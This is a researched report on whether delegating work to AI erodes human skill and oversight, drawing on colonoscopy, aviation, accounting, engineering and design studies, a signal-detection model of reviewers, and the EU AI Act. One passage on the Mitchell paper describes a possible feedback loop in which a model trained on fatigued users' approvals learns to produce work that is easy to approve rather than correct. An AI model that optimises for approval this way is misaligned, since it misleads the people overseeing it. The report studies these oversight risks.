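Most of the trials lasted less than an hour and tested people on the same day. Fan cites one exception, in which 120 students took a surprise test 45 days after studying. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. This shows that a loss can last, but the trial didn't test what happens when someone delegates the same work every day for years. Many of the trials were also small. Fan cites a review of 56 studies, of which only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards.

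Records of ordinary practice cover longer periods than experiments but cannot isolate the cause of a change. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer competitive programmers practise differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI use, but does not establish that AI caused the difference. The best-known evidence on experienced staff, such as doctors who perform colonoscopies, does not come from randomised trials either.

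Experts may respond differently from learners. Contractor and Reyes report that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, perhaps because senior lawyers can see why the AI's wording is better or worse than their own, while juniors can only accept it. The trial's registration, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, states that the lawyers also received training in how to use AI for drafting, so the tool may not account for all of the improvement.

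For designers, the experiments bear more on never-skilling than on forgetting. Shen and Tamkin's developers and the Turkish pupils were learning something new, like a junior designer who has not yet drawn many routine screens. The trials give good reason to worry about juniors if the tool gives them finished answers. They provide much less evidence about older designers who learned to draw years ago and have now stopped.

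## Workplaces where people came to rely on automation

Doctors, pilots, accountants and engineers began handing skilled work to machines years before designers could, and many already had long careers by then. These cases can show what happens to an established skill when a machine takes over the work, though other causes are harder to rule out than in an experiment.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

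In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. It is a standard measure of quality because patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems analyse the video during the examination and mark anything that looks like a polyp.

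Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that adopted AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists, with an average of nearly 28 years of experience, carried out both sets. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

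The later group of patients was slightly younger, which should lower the rate, and included more men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, midway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the doctors had begun to hurry.

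Two results make it harder to blame lost skill alone. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than before they had any AI. They may have lost skill that the tool only partly made up for, or these patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall was also uneven. The rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men, and the men's drop could be chance. It is hard to see why the software would harm women's skill more. The women started with an unusually high rate, and unusually high rates tend to fall when measured again.

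Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been paying less attention rather than losing skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that people who get used to such a tool become less motivated and less focused without it, and cited an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the AI was on. In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation", arguing that doctors practise less of what the tool does reliably and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. They considered this unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong, and they recommended regular practice with it switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that their study was only meant to generate hypotheses.

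Two other studies found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists who worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, spent three years studying a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. In their author commentary (2026), they give the number of endoscopists as 53.

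| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 13 | 53 |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| AI use when unaided work was measured | Still used on other days | Withdrawn | Still used in other rooms |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma | A polyp of 5 mm or more | An adenoma |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% before, 27.2% after. Less experienced: 31.9% before, 36.3% after | Did not decline |

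Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so the loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would fit a lapse of attention. The Japanese results fit this explanation less well, because AI remained in use there too. But people tend to improve over three years, which could hide a loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also notes that the Japanese team included developers of the AI system.

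The Norwegian study is weaker evidence about experts than it seems. AI did not help the experienced endoscopists find more polyps, so they may hardly have relied on it. Their results also do not rule out a true fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced endoscopists did find more with AI (39.5% against 31.9%), but three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after it was removed.

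The Polish study is the only one in which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even found better quality measures among endoscopists who had trained with AI, though it included only six people.

Any loss of skill also has to be weighed against what the tool adds while it is in use. In a trial across American veterans' hospitals, detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 sites that received AI and fell slightly at the 97 that did not, according to GI & Hepatology News. A quarter of the endoscopists who answered a survey there still worried about relying on it too much.

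Some lost skills stop mattering. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon whom Tanner (2026) quotes in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later, they can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. But hospitals could not have known that in advance, and in the meantime patients needed surgeons who could do both open and keyhole or robotic surgery.

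### Pilots and reactor operators

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that they used it for 90% of flight time, according to the summary of *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a government audit.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots controlled the aircraft and scanned their instruments fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight was "flat-out intellectual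 work".

Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier, so they could not show that the pilots' performance had declined. But they found that performance on the mental tasks was related to how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying. Pilots who mentally follow the flight may therefore stay in practice without touching the controls, although pilots who are good at navigation may also find it easier to stay interested.

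Recent practice with the controls also seems to matter. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a simulator study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. This is compatible with Casner's result, since pilots who fly acceptably by hand may still fly better when they have done it recently. If drawing works the same way, how recently a designer has drawn may predict her skill better than her years of experience.

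American regulators require some recent practice. Gan and Gan describe the rules:

- An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.
- A reactor operator at a nuclear plant must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in each quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming the job.
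- Reactor operators must also pass an operating test and practise certain abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary.

The landing rule keeps pilots familiar with the aircraft, but three landings give them little practice at the navigation they struggled with in Casner's simulator. The yearly test for reactor operators is more useful to a regulator because it measures what operators can do, not only how often they have worked.

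In 2013, after an increase in handling errors, the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. The U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reviewed the FAA's oversight in 2016. According to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016), the auditors interviewed managers at nine of 81 airlines and found that the FAA had not evaluated whether pilots were flying by hand more and was poorly placed to find out how often they did. The head of a design team could make the same mistake by telling designers to keep sketching without checking whether they do.

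### Accountants who lost their software

The pilots and endoscopists regularly worked without the machine, but the accountants studied by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, had used an automated system continuously for more than a decade. The system was ordinary software, not AI. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that when it was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

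Rinta-Kahila and co-workers explained how relying on automation can erode skill in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study of an accounting firm. As people relied more on the software, they became complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, stopped keeping up their own knowledge and checked its output less carefully, which made them more dependent on it. Managers became complacent too, so neither they nor the staff necessarily noticed the loss of skill, even though the accountants were still responsible for the results.

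This is the clearest case here of experienced employees losing the ability to work unaided, the last of the six predictions. But the evidence is what people at one firm remembered and reported. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, and some of the difficulty may have come from changes in staff or procedures over ten years. Convenience and inattention explain the loss at least as well as control by employers does.

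### Two structures that failed after computer analysis

Structural engineers are closer to designers because they also decide what to make. People often cite two failures as proof that computers have left engineers unable to check a result by hand.

The concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord on 23 August 1991 while its builders were lowering it in the water. A wall cracked, and the sea came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The research organisation SINTEF investigated and found two errors. The engineers had used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. They had divided the structure badly around some of the joints, so the program underestimated the shear force there by almost half. They had also anchored the steel reinforcement poorly there.

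A rough hand calculation might have exposed the first error, and people who could do one were evidently still available. Collins and co-workers reported in *The Failure of an Offshore Platform* (1997) that engineers designed the replacement largely with methods from the slide-rule era, because waiting for a new computer analysis would have taken too long. The problem was that nobody had used those skills to check the original result.

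The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978, a few hours after thousands of people had watched a basketball game there. Lev Zetlin Associates, which investigated for the city, blamed inadequate bracing of the steel bars in the roof's top layer. The designers' computer model treated those bars as braced at their midpoints, but the real connections did not brace them properly. The designers had also underestimated the weight of the roof. Other investigators disagreed about what set off the collapse, and one blamed a weld.

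During construction, the Hartford roof sagged about twice as much as the computer analysis had predicted, a warning that required no calculation to recognize. When the engineers heard about it, they replied that some difference between theory and reality was to be expected. This looks more like too much trust in the analysis than an inability to do arithmetic, and a hand calculation that assumed the same bracing would also have been wrong.

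In both cases, the loss of hand-calculation skill is an inference, because the investigators examined the structures and the calculations but did not test what the engineers could do without a computer. Engineers also made such mistakes before they had computers. The Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907 after its designers, working by hand, underestimated its weight and its builders kept going while parts of it were visibly bending.

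### Software engineers at Anthropic

In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Employees said they used Claude, the company's AI model, in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work, and they generally kept high-level design and questions of taste for themselves.

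The report describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by using it. One employee worried less about losing the ability to code alone than about losing the ability "to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". A security engineer had seen Claude propose a clever solution that only an experienced person would recognise as dangerous. A senior engineer said they knew what a right answer looked like because they had learned to program the hard way, and that they would be more worried if they were starting their career.

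Others disagreed. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they would come back if needed. Another questioned the idea of getting rusty, because it depended on programming one day going back to how it had been. Some occasionally worked without Claude to stay sharp.

Many of the engineers in the study were doing a wider range of work than before, which counts against the prediction that employers will split jobs, at least at a rich company with highly paid staff. One who normally worked on servers had built a complex user interface by prompting, and the company's designers were surprised to learn who had made it. The engineer said they could not have made it alone, which supports the prediction that knowledge will pass to systems other people own.

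None of this measures skill. The employees were not anonymous to Anthropic, which sells the tool, and the researchers interviewed the first 53 people who responded. They also acknowledge a study by METR, a research nonprofit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. People who misjudge their speed may also overestimate or underestimate their skill.

Usage records are firmer evidence of how closely people were supervising. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages in a coding session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to 21. The engineers had fewer chances to notice a mistake during the work. The models have become much more capable since then.

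### How closely these jobs resemble design

An endoscopist who uses AI still moves the camera and looks at the bowel, whereas a designer who prompts for a pharmacy screen sees it only when it is finished. Because she has given up much more of the work, she could lose more skill than the endoscopists in Poland did. On the other hand, spotting a polyp in a moving picture takes constant vigilance, and she can look at a still screen for as long as her manager allows. An endoscopist can also find out from a laboratory whether a polyp was an adenoma, while the designer has no laboratory test for whether a screen is confusing, although she could watch patients try to use it.

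If designers are like Casner's pilots, a designer who has spent three years prompting an AI may still be able to draw a tidy layout but have more trouble keeping the whole process of reordering a prescription in her head, including what happens to a patient whose prescription expires halfway through. A drawing test would not reveal that problem. The comparison is weaker for emergencies, because a pilot may have seconds to take over from a failed autopilot, while a designer whose AI tool stops working can usually wait until the next day.

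The accountants' routine tasks followed known procedures, which they could presumably look up and relearn. A designer could also relearn how to prepare a file for the printer, but she couldn't relearn from a manual how to notice that a page is crowded. Structural engineering is closer to design, and Sleipner and Hartford show that capable people can overlook a serious fault when a finished analysis looks convincing. An architect or industrial designer can face the same danger. Faults in an interface are usually cheaper to repair, so its designer and her employer have less reason to look for them before release.

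Anthropic's engineers used the tools most similar to the designer's, and they too spent more time judging work they had not made. But programmers can run automatic tests on their code, which catch many errors, though not the dangerous kind that the security engineer described. Designers have fewer such tests, so more depends on what they can see for themselves while the tool is working normally. The colonoscopy and flying studies mostly measured how well people manage without the machine, which is a different skill from finding its mistakes.

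## Whether a designer who no longer makes can still check

Warnings that AI will weaken human oversight often rest on the idea that people have to do a job to be able to check it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on automated industrial processes. Engineers had automated the ordinary work and left operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. But operators had kept the skills they needed to take over by doing that ordinary work. Bainbridge added that the people watching the early automated plants had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience.

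Applied to designers, the argument runs:

1. Finding the faults in an AI's designs takes tacit skill.
2. Designers get that skill by making things, and it fades when they stop.
3. Delegating craft work to AI stops them making things.
4. Delegation therefore weakens oversight.

Bainbridge's operators had to take control in an emergency, whereas a designer mostly checks an AI's output for errors. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat these as different jobs in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They write that success at detecting errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the person is and how well the available remedies work. A better AI tool could make errors rarer or easier to see even as the designer becomes less capable. So even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the tools stay the same.

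### Which faults take an experienced eye

Software can find some faults by measuring. The main web accessibility guidelines require ordinary text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 against its background, and a program can calculate that for every word on a screen. If a drawing puts a 20.1 mm pin in a 20 mm hole, CAD software can flag the clash. A junior who has never drawn a screen or a bracket can run these checks as well as someone with thirty years' experience, so the checks take no tacit skill.

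Other faults show up when people try to use the design. If the pharmacy chain watches patients reorder their medicines, it will soon see that they keep pressing the wrong button. Running such a test takes skill, but not skill at drawing. It also helps to know which faults to look for. If one patient in ten has an expired prescription, a test with five randomly chosen patients has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including nobody with one, in which case the missing reorder button will go unnoticed. A designer who suspects the problem can invite patients with expired prescriptions.

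Some faults can pass both kinds of check:

- *A misleading flow.* The patient completes every step and reads "Request received". She assumes that her medicine is on its way, but her doctor still has to approve it. In a test she would finish quickly and say that she was satisfied.
- *An unbuildable joint.* A window meets a wall neatly in the architect's model and no parts overlap, but once the frame is in place nobody can reach the gap to seal it.
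- *A wrong brief.* Patients run out of medicine because the reminders arrive too late, and the chain has asked for a more attractive reorder screen. Any check that compares the screen with the brief will pass it.

A builder will discover the faulty joint on site, and angry patients will report the faulty flow, but an experienced designer may suspect these faults early, while they are still cheap to fix. Once she has explained a fault, her team can turn it into a rule, such as trying every flow with an expired prescription, and software can then apply that rule. The share of faults that takes tacit skill to find should therefore shrink for familiar products and grow again when a team designs something new. No known study has counted design faults by how they were found, so the size of that share is unknown.

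AI reviewers may also learn to look for such faults, but the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was still far too lenient in July 2026.

When a design passes its automatic checks, people may also become less careful about what those checks don't cover. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy and experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. A designer could make the same mistake with a polished screen that has good contrast and even spacing, and so fail to look for faults she has the skill to find.

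### Critics, editors and art directors

Many people judge work well without recent practice at making it. An editor who has never written a novel can tell when one is too slow, and an art director who hasn't laid out a page in years can still judge a layout.

Most art directors once laid out pages themselves, though. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists five or more years of related work experience as typical for entering the occupation, and many art directors begin as graphic designers or illustrators. Their careers are good evidence that people can keep their judgement for years after they stop making things. But their careers don't show whether someone could acquire that judgement without ever making anything, and neither does the experience of Bainbridge's first operators.

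Editors and critics are a better test, because many of them have never written a novel or designed a building. But critics usually judge whether finished work succeeds, and clients don't rely on an architecture critic to notice that a window will leak. Editors do something closer to a designer's job because they find faults in unfinished work and suggest repairs. They have usually read many manuscripts and seen how authors revised them and how readers responded. People may therefore be able to learn to judge work without making it, provided they find out when their judgements were wrong.

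The sociologist Harry Collins tested how far someone can get without doing the work. He had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without doing their research himself. In 2006 he and a physicist answered the same written questions, and other physicists could not reliably tell which answers were his. Collins calls this ability, which he acquired by talking to practitioners, *interactional expertise*. A junior designer could learn a good deal this way while the office still has people who know how to draw. But the test did not show whether someone with this ability can find a fault that nobody has asked about.

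An experiment with basketball players suggests the opposite. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti and co-workers showed people clips of free throws, stopping each clip early. Professional players were better at predicting whether the ball would go in than coaches and sports journalists, even though the latter watched basketball for a living. Playing seems to teach people more than they can learn by watching, at least about fast body movements. The result may not apply to layout, since a crowded screen doesn't move.

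The claim that designers can learn to check only by making is therefore too strong. London's compositors could proofread a page without casting the metal for it, and some of Huang and Poon's design students said that visiting a site had helped them catch the AI's errors. But nearly all of today's reviewers learned by making, and nobody has shown that juniors can learn as well by reviewing alone. A junior with an AI tool can look at more screens in a month than his predecessors drew in a year, but he may learn little from them if he never hears which ones confused patients.

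The evidence that unused skills fade is stronger, though none of it comes from design. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and co-workers, which found that people lose unused skills faster when a task is mental or calls for accuracy than when it is physical. Casner's pilots fit that pattern. But a designer who reviews screens every day still uses part of her skill. She no longer practises working out an arrangement from nothing and discovering why her first attempts fail. No study of designers has tested whether she needs that practice to notice faults in other people's arrangements, and this is the central uncertainty in the argument.

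A designer who delegates can also keep making some things herself. The pharmacy designer could sketch her own version before prompting, or do one project in five by hand. Exercises might replace some of the practice she still loses. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But practice takes paid time, and if Braverman is right, an employer who adopted AI to save that time will probably be reluctant to spend it on practice.

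### How a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that has human reviewers and an automated checker, such as a program that looks for faults in screens. The organisation must decide how much practice and training to pay for.

The model needs a measure of how good a reviewer is. Her hit rate is the share of faulty screens that she flags, but a high hit rate means little by itself, since she could get 100% by flagging everything. Her false-alarm rate is the share of sound screens that she flags by mistake. *Sensitivity*, a standard measure from signal detection theory, combines the two:

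d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The middle is 50%, so z(50%) is 0. z(90%) is 1.282, and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound screens equally often has a d' of zero, however many she flags.

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants a reviewer to catch 90% of faults while wrongly flagging 5% of fault-free screens. She needs a d' of 1.282 − (−1.645), or about 2.93. A reviewer who catches only half the faults at the same false-alarm rate has a d' of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645.

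When a person and a checker have independent evidence about a fault, the square of their combined d' is the sum of the squares of their individual d' values. The reviewer who catches half the faults has a d' squared of 2.71. A checker with a d' of 2.5 adds 6.25, for a total of 8.96. Their combined d' is the square root of that, 2.993, which is enough to catch 91.1% of faults. To catch 90% without the checker, the reviewer would need a d' squared of 8.56, more than three times what she has. A reviewer who performs very well with the tool may therefore be far from able to do so without it.

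The sum is too optimistic if the designer and the checker miss the same faults, as they will when both rely on the same faulty design guidelines. The same is true if she accepts whatever the checker reports.

Gan and Gan then simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checkers. Each aimed to minimise the combined cost of errors, practice and training. The checker worked for a long time and then failed.

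| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These are simulated figures, based on assumed costs and rates of forgetting. Nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

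In the model, reviewers end up least skilled when the checker is best, because their skill is then less valuable day to day. If the checker already catches nearly everything, a more skilled reviewer catches few additional errors, and the organisation cannot justify the cost of her practice. This happens even though nobody is careless. The organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the losses from its errors, whereas the accounting firm's managers became complacent without noticing. Even a well-run studio could therefore end up with reviewers who can hardly check anything by themselves.

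Buying the better checker might still be the right choice. Over a long run of working and failed periods, the organisation with the best checker missed 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. While the checkers were down, the first missed 41.3% and the second 23.0%. So delegation can make people worse at checking and still improve oversight on average. But the average is misleading if the worst errors occur while the checker is down, which could happen if a change to the product both introduces faults and makes the checker fail.

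An organisation that does not bear the full harm of its errors keeps even less skill. When it used the middle checker and bore only 30% of the harm, its reviewers caught 23% of errors at the first failure rather than 50%. A design agency that delivers the pharmacy's screen and never hears from the patients has a similar incentive.

Organisations can also prepare for a failure by accepting more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, reviewers who had been working with the best checker catch 50.6% of errors when it first fails, rather than 21.5%. A studio would then hold back many more screens with no errors for a second look. Retraining takes longer to help. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, reviewers lose a tenth of their skill each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, so the organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs.

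Designers can usually wait for an unavailable checker to come back, so a checker that keeps running but misses problems it wasn't built to catch is worse for them. Suppose the chain starts letting carers order for several patients at once, and the checker passes every screen because it has no test for mixing up two people's medicines. Gan and Gan's calculation applies only once someone recognises the failure, and until then the designers have no particular reason to check more closely.

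A contrast checker may never have been much use for finding misleading flows or wrong briefs, so a better one leaves a studio with as much reason as before to pay for someone who can find them. But designers may have learned to notice bad contrast and bad briefs through the same routine work. If the studio drops that work because software now handles contrast, it may accidentally lose the skill of spotting bad briefs. Gan and Gan's model doesn't capture this because it treats each skill as a separate detection task.

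Some tools instead make an expert's judgement more valuable, as Rosenbrock's design program did by showing engineers the consequences of their choices. Even in the model, human skill and the checker can reinforce each other when the allowed false-alarm rate is below about 2.3% and few errors are caught.

### Planting faults in a studio's work

A studio can measure how well its designers check by planting known faults, as Gan and Gan suggest for other organisations. It would first choose a fault that matters, such as a screen that leaves some patients with no next step. It would then collect 200 screens that experienced people had already examined closely and plant the fault in half of them. Designers would review some sets with the automated checker and others without it, seeing each screen only once. Scoring the checker alone on the same screens would show how much of its evidence the designers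 were using.

Suppose a designer working without the checker flags 70 of 100 faulty screens and 10 of 100 sound ones. Her d' is 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.8. A year later she flags 60 faulty screens and 10 sound ones, and her d' falls to about 1.5. The drop could easily be chance, because Gan and Gan put the standard error for a test of this size at about 0.25. The test also takes nearly 17 hours, at five minutes for each of the 200 screens. Small studios would have to pool their results, and even then they could detect only large losses.

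Planted faults are also limited to those somebody thought of. It is easy to remove a button, but hard to plant a wrong brief that experts would agree is wrong. A studio could get closer to realistic faults by taking its own past designs that were released with a serious fault, restoring the versions that were approved, and mixing them with designs that worked. The fairest people to test would be new staff who had never heard about the failures.

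To test whether making designs helps people check them, a company could introduce the AI tool to its teams in random order and randomly choose some designers to keep drawing by hand. If those designers later found more planted faults without the checker than colleagues who had only reviewed designs, Bainbridge's argument would apply to design. If both groups did equally well, reviewing may be enough to maintain the skill of checking, at least for people who had once learned to draw.

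### Keeping reviewers in practice

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one step after another stop paying attention, and those who no longer do the task lose the knowledge they need to judge it. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in which developers treat a tired user's approval as a sign of good work and train the next model on it, and the model learns to produce work that is easy to approve. An interface generator trained this way might produce more polished interfaces without getting better at handling expired prescriptions.

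They want developers to design tools that require some effort from the user. A tool could ask the user to record her own view before it displays the AI's recommendation, require her to verify a step that would be hard to reverse, or group related changes so that she can judge them together. The first option would suit a designer. If she spent ten minutes sketching how the reorder screen should work before seeing the generated one, she would keep some practice at making and have something to compare it with. She might like the tool less, though, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people do.

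Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to have people regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs. They say employers should choose reviewers who don't benefit when the work is approved, and drop targets that reward output alone. They also recommend planting errors for reviewers to find, and giving anyone who misses too many a break, a different task or retraining.

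Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge performance. Tests with planted faults would let a studio's managers score each designer's judgement, a kind of measurement Taylor would have wanted for his machinists. Designers may reasonably want a say in who sees those scores before they agree to the tests.

The paper bases its argument on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Its evidence that AI use weakens thinking includes workers' own accounts and a study that recorded brain activity while people wrote essays with AI. Reduced activity during a task does not show a lasting loss of skill. Much of the evidence also concerns people who used AI to do a task, so it does not show that checking the AI's work made them worse.

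Mitchell and colleagues consider an objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an AI agent takes actions that the user has to keep up with. This reply is stronger for a designer who comes in to find that an agent has built forty screens and their code overnight than for one who generates a screen at a time and can evaluate each much as she would a search result.

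Another objection is that better explanations and records of what the AI did will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these help, but point out that people seldom read them closely and that the explanations can be wrong. Many were wrong in the audit of interface generators that Chen and colleagues cite.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not help much. A 2010 review cited by Gan and Gan found that experts also show this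 bias and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* applies to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. A designer without the power to delay a release would not meet that standard. But as Gan and Gan point out, the AI Act does not specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. An employer could comply by appointing someone who learned the job before AI arrived, without training a successor. American rules for reactor operators are stricter, since they require recent practice and a yearly test.

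Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

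Most design tools will probably remain outside these rules even after those dates. An AI system counts as high-risk under the product rules if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that controls when a lift's doors close, because a malfunction could injure someone. An AI tool that helped an industrial designer draw the lift's control panel is not a component of the lift. The guidelines do not mention design software, so this is an inference from their test. The July amendment slightly strengthens the inference, because under its preamble a system meant solely for user assistance, automation or convenience has no safety function. A component can still qualify if its failure would endanger people.

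The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include designing screens, products or buildings either. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting job applicants' CVs. So the pharmacy chain would eventually have to assign competent people to oversee an AI that ranks applicants for a design job, but not one that designs its reorder screen, even though a confusing screen could leave a patient without medicine.

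Any organisation in the EU that uses AI at work, including a design studio, must already take measures to support its staff's *AI literacy*. The duty used to require a sufficient level of literacy, but since the July amendment employers no longer have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A studio could meet this duty with a course on how the tool works and where it tends to go wrong, without giving its designers any time to draw.

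## What designers say about their skills and their worth

Researchers have asked many designers how they think delegating craft work to AI is affecting their skills. A designer is the best available source on some matters, such as whether her manager told her to use a tool, how many prompts she wrote before she got a usable screen, and whether she is still proud of her work. She is a less reliable judge of her own ability. The accountants in Rinta-Kahila's study discovered what they had forgotten only after they lost their software. A designer could also make the opposite mistake and conclude, after reading about deskilling, that she is losing skills when she is not.

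Mehta (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Tools on Design Thinking and Skills*, describes a widening gap between designers' confidence and their competence. The paper is a practitioner's reflection on several product organisations, and Mehta did not test anyone. If the gap is real, interviews will understate any loss of skill, because the designers who have lost the most may feel as able as ever.

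### Fear of losing skill and value

*The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) gives the fullest account of how designers weigh AI's benefits against their own worth. Between May and July 2025, 15 people who worked on user experience at companies in the United States, Canada and South Korea took part in online workshops of about two and a half hours each. All but one also gave a half-hour individual interview, where they could say things they might have kept from their colleagues.

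The participants used AI mainly to save time. It resized their wireframes (plain outlines of a screen), produced polished variants and transcribed interviews. A senior product designer said it made him "10 times better".

Another product designer was less comfortable. He told the researchers he was "afraid of losing my value within this organization" and felt he was losing his core skills. He had automated transcribing interviews, finding insights in them and writing product requirements for developers. The last two tasks are closer to conception than to craft, and conception was the work designers were supposed to keep when they delegated drawing to AI. His account fits Tajarmakan and Hojjati Emami's survey, in which designers used AI most while working out what to make.

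His two fears could come true separately. He thought he might seem easy to replace, and asked how he could protect himself "from this perception". If his employer comes to see him that way, his bargaining power will fall whether or not he has lost any skill.

The study's one intern worried about "what muscles are not being used" when people work with AI. The comparison fits experienced designers better, since an intern may not have developed those skills yet. Senior designers in the study thought juniors were especially likely to accept quick answers without judging them. In 2024, Li and co-workers had similarly found that experienced UX designers mostly saw AI as an assistant and thought juniors' skills were at greater risk. Much of the evidence about juniors in these studies therefore comes from the opinions of senior designers.

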